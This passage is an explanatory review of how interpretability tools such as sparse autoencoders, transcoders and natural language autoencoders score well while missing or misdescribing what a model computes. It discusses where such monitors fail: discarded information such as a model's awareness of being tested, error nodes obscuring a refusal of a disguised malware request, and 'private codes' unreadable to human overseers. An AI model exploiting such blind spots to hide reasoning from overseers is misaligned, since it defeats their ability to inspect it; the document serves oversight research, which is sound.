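Even without a baseline that makes the score look better, it is hard to tell whether an increase in loss from 3.0 to 3.18 is serious. The researcher Lucius Bushnaq has argued for comparing the damaged model with a weaker model trained with less compute. Loss falls more slowly as training continues, so a small increase in a well-trained model's loss can be equivalent to losing much of its training.

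For illustration, suppose a model's loss follows

loss = 1.8 + 1.2 × C^(−0.1)

where C is the training compute as a fraction of the full run. The finished model has a loss of 3.0. The loss was 3.18 when C was (1.2 / 1.38)^10 ≈ 0.25, so the reconstruction that recovers 98% performs like a model with a quarter of the compute. The same increase of 0.18 costs less earlier in training. For a model on this curve with a loss of 4.0, it would correspond to keeping 46% of the compute.

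Gao and colleagues report that an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss against a baseline that sets the layer's activations to zero. But GPT-4 with this SAE inserted performs like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Papers rarely report the conversion. The newest figures come from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who use a different kind of decomposition. They split the weights of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into about 10,000 simple active pieces, and train a second network to estimate which pieces matter for each token. On average about 205 do. They then read the equivalent compute off the model's own training curve:

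| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using all the pieces preserves almost all of the model's performance, but the result is no simpler to read than the original. Using only the pieces that a reader would look at, the model performs about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. This is similar to the GPT-4 figure, but the comparison is loose because Bushnaq and colleagues decompose every layer of a tiny model, while Gao and colleagues replace one layer of a very large one. Converting performance into compute also assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

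The conversion corrects the impression left by the 98% figure, but it still gives only one number for average prediction quality. A model with an SAE inserted differs from a model from early in training, even if their losses match. One might be slightly worse at everything, while the other might have lost all its knowledge of chemistry.

### Error terms in attribution graphs

Researchers also use reconstructions to trace how a model reached an answer, and the resulting trace explicitly includes the part that the reconstruction misses. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input to a block of the model called an MLP and predicts the block's output. In the paper's cross-layer version, a latent can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs as well. Substituting these predictions for every MLP's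 output gives a replacement model whose steps a person can try to read.

For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of only about 11.5%, but the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in just 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens, and errors compound as they pass through the layers.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back at each layer, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. They also hold the model's attention patterns fixed. They then build an attribution graph, whose nodes stand for prompt tokens, active latents, errors and outputs, and whose edges show how much one node contributes to another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one ends there. Exact agreement on the prompt does not show that the explanation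 is complete, since the errors supply whatever the latents miss.

Two scores measure how much of the computation goes through error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from latents and prompt tokens, weighted by how much each node matters for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three steps, and at each step 20% of the input comes from errors. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. In one published example, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while an ordinary transcoder at each layer gives 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. The two graphs would seem nearly equivalent if judged by completeness alone.

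These scores are more useful to an overseer than FVE because they apply to a single prompt and show where the explanation is incomplete. But people read a pruned version of the graph, and in one example the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The scores also don't cover how the model computed its attention patterns. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to the "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

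Error nodes can also cover the part of a computation that researchers want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They note that poor reconstruction is unsurprising because the prompt was unlike typical text, but attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unlike typical text too.

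### Who decides what is noise

A defender of these tools can reply that an explanation should leave things out. A complete copy of an activation would be as unreadable as the activation itself, and some of its contents may not matter. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise could account for some of the error that larger SAEs do not remove. Bernas and colleagues' results also support the reply, since their models kept predicting well after losing most of the variance. Even KL may be too strict, because it counts small shifts among unlikely tokens that nobody wants explained.

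A low score need not mean a bad explanation, but the reply assumes that someone has checked what the tool discards. Usually the training set-up determines that. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that an SAE can stably leave a feature in its error if the feature varies widely while the existing latents are inactive. Tests on code, using SAEs trained on web text, found structure of this kind, most clearly in the handling of whitespace. Someone overseeing coding agents might well need information that these SAEs discard.

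Using KL to judge reconstruction errors has a different bias, because it misses information that doesn't affect the model's output on the evaluation text. Suppose a model's activations represent the fact that its prompt is a test, but this makes no difference to the sentence it is writing. The output's sensitivity in that direction is close to 0, so a tool can discard the information with almost no increase in KL. The same is true of a disposition that nothing in the evaluation text triggers.

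Bushnaq and colleagues apply a more demanding test. If some pieces of a model are unimportant for a token, weakening them in any combination should have little effect. They searched for the most damaging combinations and found a KL divergence of 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 25 nats after 160. They do not think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but some of the pieces their method marks as unimportant clearly matter when the combination is chosen to do damage.

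*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) gives direct evidence, from images, that the part an SAE discards can hold some of what a monitor is looking for. It adds an SAE to PatchCore, a system that detects anomalies in pictures. Across 40 categories, PatchCore alone had an average AUC of 0.872. When the detector received only the SAE's reconstruction, the average fell to 0.837, a loss of about a tenth of its advantage over guessing. Most of the signal survived, but some of it was in the error. The SAE had learned only from calibration data, so training did little to make it represent whatever was unusual about new images.

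For this reason, that study's main method edits the SAE's latents and then adds the reconstruction error back. Overseers of language models could likewise run their detectors on both the reconstruction and the error, although this helps only with hazards they can already detect.

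## High scores from dictionaries with the wrong features

An SAE can reconstruct an activation closely even if its latents are wrong, because many wrong directions can sum to nearly the right vector. This is a problem for an overseer, who reads the latents one at a time, and adding back what the SAE leaves out doesn't correct them.

Researchers usually rank SAEs with a sparsity-reconstruction plot, which shows FVE against L0. Each SAE is one point, and training the same design at several sparsity settings gives a curve. A design ranks highest if its curve lies above the others, because it then reconstructs better with the same number of active latents. People who use the plot this way treat the choice of L0 as a preference and assume that, at any given L0, the SAE with the smaller error has the better dictionary.

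### How mixing features lowers the error

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the second assumption fails when L0 is too low and features tend to occur together.

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each adds its direction to the activation whenever it is active. Out of 100 tokens, 20 have only A, 5 have only B, 10 have both and 65 have neither. B is active on a third of the tokens with A but 7% of the tokens without it. Suppose we train an SAE that has two latents but can use only one per token.

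The correct dictionary has one latent pointing along A and one along B. It reconstructs the single-feature tokens exactly. On each of the 10 tokens with both features, it has to drop one feature, which gives a squared error of 1, so its average error is 10/100 = 0.1.

A mixed dictionary keeps the A latent but points the other latent halfway between A and B. It exactly reconstructs the 10 tokens that have both features. It reconstructs the 5 tokens with B alone less accurately, with an error of 0.5 each, because the halfway direction captures only half of B's squared length. The average error is 2.5/100 = 0.025.

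The variance of these activations is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.3375, so

FVE of the correct dictionary = 1 − 0.1/0.3375 ≈ 0.70

FVE of the mixed dictionary = 1 − 0.025/0.3375 ≈ 0.93

Both dictionaries use a latent on 35 of the 100 tokens, so they have the same L0, and the wrong one sits directly above the correct one on the plot. Training would not stay at the correct dictionary even if it started there, since tilting the B latent by just 5 degrees towards A lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.083. If the SAE can use two latents per token, the correct dictionary has the lower error, at 0 compared with 0.025 for the wrong one.

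Mixing makes both latents harder to use. Suppose A means that the text is code and B means that a file is about to be deleted. The A latent is inactive on 10 of the 30 code tokens. The other latent responds twice as strongly to A and B together as to B alone, so someone who labels it from its strongest examples will probably write "code that deletes files" and may overlook deletions outside code.

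Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same drift in trained SAEs. They generated data from five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then initialized another SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and four of its latents picked up a component of the feature correlated with the rest. When they made the correlations negative, those latents picked up a negative component instead. Negative correlations are very common in language, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component.

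Their larger model has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. SAEs trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. They also built an SAE from the true features, restricted it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained one on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had the lower squared error, 2.73 compared with 4.88 for the correct one. At an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, even though their latents barely resembled any true feature.

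A method that always found the true features would therefore score worse on the plot than methods that learned wrong ones, at every L0 below the true one. SAEs that began training with too low an L0 still had many wrong latents after it was raised to the correct value, whereas those that began with too high an L0 recovered when it was lowered.

### Estimating the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the SAE's decoder directions. Most features are absent from any given token, so in a correct dictionary most latents should point nearly at right angles to the token's activation. Latents that contain pieces of other features will overlap with activations where their own feature is absent. In the two-feature example, the activation of a token with A alone has a projection of 0 on the correct B latent and 0.71 on the mixed one.

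To compute the score, they take a batch of b activations, subtract the decoder bias from each, and project the results onto all h latent directions. They sort the b × h projections from largest to smallest, and the score is the value at position n × b. n must be well above any plausible L0, so that this value comes from latents that should be inactive. About half of h works well. They repeat this for SAEs trained at different L0s and look for the lowest score. In the 50-feature model, the lowest score occurs at the true L0 of 11.

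They also tried the score on SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a test of whether a few latents can identify a given concept. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. If their estimate is right, many labelled latents are mixtures of features.

The check is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is too high. For one Gemma layer, the score's minimum lies somewhere in a long flat stretch above the sharp rise, so a researcher has to judge the right point by eye. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. A list of 200 active latents per token is also much harder to read than a list of 50.

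### Recovering thousands of known features

The toy models above have fewer features than dimensions, so their features don't have to overlap. Korznikov and colleagues tested a case closer to the superposition hypothesis, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0, then checked which true features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

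In their more realistic version, feature frequencies have a long tail, ranging from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. They trained four SAE designs. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9% each.

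The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. With this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, while the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarest half of the dictionary with almost no drop in FVE.

In the simpler version of the experiment, where every feature is active on 1 in 160 inputs, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. This shows that the problem was solvable and that training for sparse reconstruction can find true features. But in the same setting, the other three designs had an FVE of about 0.67 and recovered almost no features (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK). TopK's success also depended on equal frequencies, since its recovery dropped to 43% when some features became rare.

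Another objection is that all these data use linear features, meaning that each activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions. Real models may represent some concepts differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, reply that SAEs are also built on the assumption that features are linear, so a design that fails when this is true is unlikely to work on a real model. That is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but SAEs could still recover more or less than 7 to 9% of the features in a language model.

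SynthSAEBench is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs, Matryoshka SAEs had the latents closest to the true features despite poor FVE. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose each latent to fit what the earlier ones left over, had high FVE but latents that matched the true features poorly. Their flexible selection improves reconstruction by fitting the accidental overlap between feature directions.

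Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark and got a different picture. The recovery figure in this table is the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent, with 20 latents active:

| Design | FVE | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here FVE and recovery rank the four designs in the same order, with Matryoshka last. The two teams used different training settings, which presumably explains why their results disagree. FVE can therefore rank designs well in one set-up and badly in another, and a researcher who doesn't know the true features can't directly check which case applies.

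### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with handicapped ones. One kind has random latent directions that stay fixed during training. Another has a random encoder, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. In a milder version, the latent directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

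They compared these SAEs on four measures: FVE, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the passages that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate it. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Causal editing swaps latents between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and tests whether this changes the model's answer about the city's country without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

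These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

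The SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these measures do not prove that an SAE has found the model's features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Partly frozen dictionaries can still learn. With frozen directions, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and sparse probing depends only on that. Under the milder constraint, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within the allowed range of any latent. That rules out near-perfect matches,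 but partial ones could still support useful edits. When they tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and FVE fell from 0.785 to 0.691.

Across 30 comparisons covering two models and two designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen ones on FVE in all 30, on one-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the comparisons could have missed some real differences. Causal editing was also a weak test in the two layers not shown above, where every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

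FVE was therefore the measure that most reliably separated trained SAEs from frozen ones, but only because the researchers had frozen SAEs to compare with. An FVE of 0.785 would look respectable in a paper, and readers could not tell from it that the latent directions are mostly random. The reply also does little to defend interpretability scores. If latents with mostly random directions get labels that predict their activity almost as well as those of trained latents, a convincing label is poor evidence that the model uses that direction. TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions also stayed competitive. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic SAEs to investigate whether some of the measures may themselves be unreliable.

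### Different dictionaries from different runs

If SAEs find features that a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find many of the same ones. Researchers can test this without ground truth, and reconstruction scores are a poor substitute for the test. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares the similarity between runs with the similarity between random dictionaries. After short training runs, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the latent directions of different runs match only about as well as random ones (within 1.5%). With longer training, the directions agree more, but the latents' activation patterns and effects come to agree more slowly.

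Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and generally very close at 25 million. They measured it by loss recovered with a baseline of zeros, which tends to make differences look small. They also paired the latents of each SAE with those of the reference, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the same reference latent. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

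| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Looser matches can be misleading. In one pair with moderate cosine similarity, the small SAE's latent had a label about medical topics such as cancer, while the reference latent's label was about mathematical expressions and code.

Even these low percentages may make the method look better than it is. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs shared a random starting point. Runs with independent starts might agree less. However, 100% is not a realistic target, because two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would also differ from each other.

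Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed, and checked how often each latent in one SAE had a counterpart in the others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

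Removing the unstable latents lowered FVE only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable latents lowered it much more. The model's next-token loss followed the same pattern. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capitals and punctuation. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the SAEs often find the same region but divide it into different directions.

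This weakens the claim that unstable latents are just noise. It does not help an overseer much, because the overseer reads individual latents, which change from run to run. The shared region is also large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space. The finding that unstable latents matter little is based on averages over ordinary text, which hide rare features.

Instability across runs is partly fixable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and used them to initialize a new SAE, which had nearly the usual FVE after brief training. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that tying each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction makes the learned latents more consistent across runs. But a latent that appears in every run can still be wrong. In the two-feature example, the training objective favors the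 mixture in every run.

### Matching directions with different effects

Most of these studies count a feature as recovered if a latent's direction matches the feature's, and count two latents as the same if their directions match. An overseer also needs the latent to be active when the feature is present, which a matching direction doesn't guarantee.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third features point in opposite directions. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite features mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions represents this with latent values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These values reconstruct the activation perfectly, but they miss the third feature and rank the first above the second, which is twice as strong.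 No tool could recover the strengths from this activation alone, because it no longer contains that information. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs can recover the true features when these are extremely sparse, so that two are almost never active together.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a further problem, caused by opposite features, in a toy model. The model squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A TopK SAE with four active latents appeared to recover all 22, with absolute cosines of at least 0.90. But two of the matched latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active when their feature was present. In both cases the SAE had learned one latent for a pair of opposite features. The latent can only take positive values, so it responds to one feature and never to the other.

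A monitor watching such a latent would always miss the second feature, although pushing the latent to negative values produces that feature in the model's output. In an SAE with 13 active latents, 3 of the 18 apparent recoveries were inactive in the same way. Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, but nearly all of those matches fell below the 0.90 threshold. This fault is easy to fix, because comparing signed cosines instead of absolute ones would catch the opposite pairs. Bal's counts are also unstable, since the 13-latent design recovered 11% of the features in one set of runs and 18 of 22 (82%) in a later one.

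In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) directly tested the effects of latents in two image models. Li used direction to pair latents from SAEs with different seeds, then removed each latent in a pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

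When Li matched trained latents with those of SAEs whose directions stayed random, no pair passed, although the random SAEs explained 82% and 86% of the variance in two of the settings. A random direction is very unlikely to come close enough to a trained one to pass, so the result for trained SAEs is more informative. In the worst setting, a researcher who switched from a useful latent in one trained SAE to its closest match in another would get a noticeably different effect about seven times out of eight.

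## High scores from text explanations that make false claims

Wrong dictionaries are hard to detect because nobody can look up a model's true features. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give researchers more to check because many claims in their explanations concern the text the model has just read. Anyone with the transcript can see when an explanation includes an invented name or quotation. These inventions, called confabulations, are common even in NLAs with high reconstruction scores.

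### Anthropic's checks on its own NLAs

NLA training does not reward true statements, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the explanations contain false ones. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on passages of ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each explanation into claims that the passage could confirm or refute, and judged each one. Its judgments were generally reliable but included some mistakes.

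Broad claims were true more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean history, a broad claim might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, while a specific one might name a king or give a supposed quotation. Most of the false claims were related to the passage. For example, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that didn't appear in the passage. Claims that recurred at several of the last ten token positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims in the explanations and give less weight to single details.

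They also tested whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the squared error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy, so the test is weak evidence about whether any single claim is true.

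The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose, although training might be expected to remove false claims if they contribute less to the score. Šekrst and Geld suggest a different reading of the deletion test, that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the passage rather than to whether it is true. This reading predicts the same results, because true claims are closest to the passage, followed by related falsehoods and then unrelated ones.

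A false detail can survive training. Suppose an activation contains the information that a passage is about a Joseon king, but not which king. The verbalizer produces a name, usually the wrong one. Because these names are unreliable, the reconstructor learns to treat any of them as "some Joseon king". The error then doesn't lower the reconstruction score, and the name even raises it by conveying the dynasty.

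The reward doesn't cover writing quality, which declined steadily during training. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a logarithm from the reward formula gave much better writing at the same FVE. Two NLAs with equal scores can therefore produce explanations that differ considerably in readability.

### Higher rates in open models

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in early 2026. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev describes its outputs as often plausible but very lossy, and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding text. Later studies of open models support this description.

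Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, evaluated four NLAs that Anthropic had released and trained three more with the same method. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. These are the shares of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

| Model under study | Released NLA | New NLA, same method | Flow-NLA |
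|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

"Did not support" is a strict standard. A correct description of what the model predicts will come next might fail it, because that information isn't in the text yet. Still, many of the errors are plain inventions. One source text gives a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

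In the new NLAs, confabulation grew as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues combined the share of bad claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which correlated with FVE over training at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. A rising score is therefore not evidence that explanations are becoming more truthful. These correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation, because almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with FVE. The explanations became more useful for answering questions about the text over the same period.

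It isn't clear why these rates rose while Anthropic's stayed flat. The models, training data and judges all differed. Training may also make explanations more specific, which would raise the share of false claims even if the verbalizer described themes as well as before.

The table's last column suggests that the growth is partly avoidable. In ordinary NLA training, the best reconstruction depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation narrows this to east or west. The average is zero before and after, so this useful information earns no reward. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" now rules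 out north and earns a reward.

Flow-NLA was about as useful as the ordinary method and kept confabulation near or below its level at the start of training. The reward still doesn't check claims against the text, and more than 60% of claims remained unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues note that they ran the models differently, which limits how much of the improvement they can credit to the new objective.

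### Starting from false explanations

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested more directly how much a high score depends on the explanations being true. In a July 2026 experiment, they trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. One had the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, they asked Claude to replace the usual list of features with related nonsense in which every statement was false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The rest of the training was the same.

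The false start initially lowered the reconstructor's FVE, which was 0.33 with Claude's texts and 0.61 with the ordinary texts. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap. Denamganaï, citing the experiment, reports final scores of 0.68 for the NLA with the false start and 0.70 for the normal one.

Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in explanations of 1,000 new passages, with partial credit for claims that were partly right. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage, whether or not it describes the model's computation. Only 0.7% of claims were plausible after the false start, compared with 7.6% after the normal one, even though FVE differed by only 0.02.

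Reinforcement learning made the first NLA slightly more truthful, from 0.08% to 0.7%. But it made the normal NLA less truthful, with plausible claims falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. The normal NLA lost most of the truthfulness it had gained from Claude's guesses, while its score rose.

In a companion test, Zhang and Turner had Claude end every explanation by calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within 100 iterations, about an eighth of the way through reinforcement learning. Because it was the same for every activation, it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up part of a 150-token limit. When they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the explanations instead, only 0.6% still mentioned it after 200 iterations. Training is therefore good at removing text that carries no information. False claims that change with the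 input can carry information, and these survived.

### Two ways for false text to score well

Zhang and Turner propose two explanations, one of which is that a few true statements account for most of the score. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the passage's last words correctly.

*Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) examines the NLA for Gemma-3-12B, whose explanations nearly always have three parts: a description of the kind of document, a comment on a quotation from the context, and an account of the final token. Removing the last part raised reconstruction error much more than removing the other two together. The format probably comes from the warm-start prompt, which includes an instruction to give a final feature about the end of the text. Activations at full words were also easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation,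 presumably because a word such as "rhythmic" already reveals much of what the model is processing.

Zhang and Turner then trained an NLA whose warm start used only Claude's last paragraphs. It reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 iterations, close to the 0.70 that the full version reached in 780. If this pattern holds generally, much of a good score comes from identifying a token the overseer can read in the transcript.

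This pattern does not always hold. *NLA thought anchors* studies activations as a model approaches its answer and finds that the explanation's first sentence matters most for reconstruction. The most important part of an explanation may depend on the task and on where in the text the activation comes from.

The other proposed explanation is that false statements vary with the input in a way the reconstructor can learn. For example, the invented names "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look like garbled versions of "Grizzell", and a reconstructor could learn to use the resemblance. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers. They did not test the idea directly.

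A quick follow-up experiment fits either explanation. It used a warm start in which the verbalizer tried to quote the last 64 tokens instead of describing them. The finished NLA had an FVE of 0.67, although its passages were largely invented. They often had the right subject or tone, and the last word was usually correct.

### Flipping one claim at a time

To find out which claims the score depends on, Dingeto used a finer test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. A language model takes one specific claim in an explanation and replaces it with a false alternative, leaving the other words alone. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activation from both versions:

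effect of the claim = score with the original text − score with the edited text

A claim is grounded if the effect exceeds a chosen threshold. The score is the corrected cosine introduced earlier.

Dingeto applied this test to the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on web text. The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. An overseer could change nearly any one of these details to something false without clearly lowering the score.

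The result depends on careful editing. One editor model that Dingeto tried changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of cases, and its oversized edits made grounding look about seven times as common. The published figures come from an editor that got 99.3% of the edits right.

The 2% figure is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to single facts. In a control experiment, a related method was tested on a topic that the activation was known to encode, and it recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the flipping test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 2.1% / 0.28 = 7.5%, though the miss rate may well be different for details than for topics. Repetition can also cause the test to miss grounded claims. If an explanation mentions France in three places, changing one of them may have little effect even though the reconstructor uses the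 information.

An ungrounded claim can still be true. However, Dingeto found that simple classifiers recovered specific facts from a single activation less accurately than the general meaning (roughly 6% compared with 18%, after correcting for chance). Many of the details are probably not in the activation in an easily readable form, and the verbalizer fills the gaps with guesses. Sampling more explanations doesn't help much. When another model chose the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%.

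### Private codes in synthetic stories

A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto studied this case with small models trained on templated stories, so every fact was known. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation from a point after the object but before the activity, so the activation cannot contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94 and contained these claims:

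| Claim | Truth | Drop in score when flipped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, ungrounded |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 | False, ungrounded |

The reconstruction depends most on "paint", which describes an event that the model had not yet reached, so the word must be giving the reconstructor some other information. Dingeto calls such wording a private code because the verbalizer and reconstructor use it in a way that a human reader would not understand. Training the two together is enough to produce a code, without any intention to hide something, because any consistent choice of words that helps the reconstructor raises the reward.

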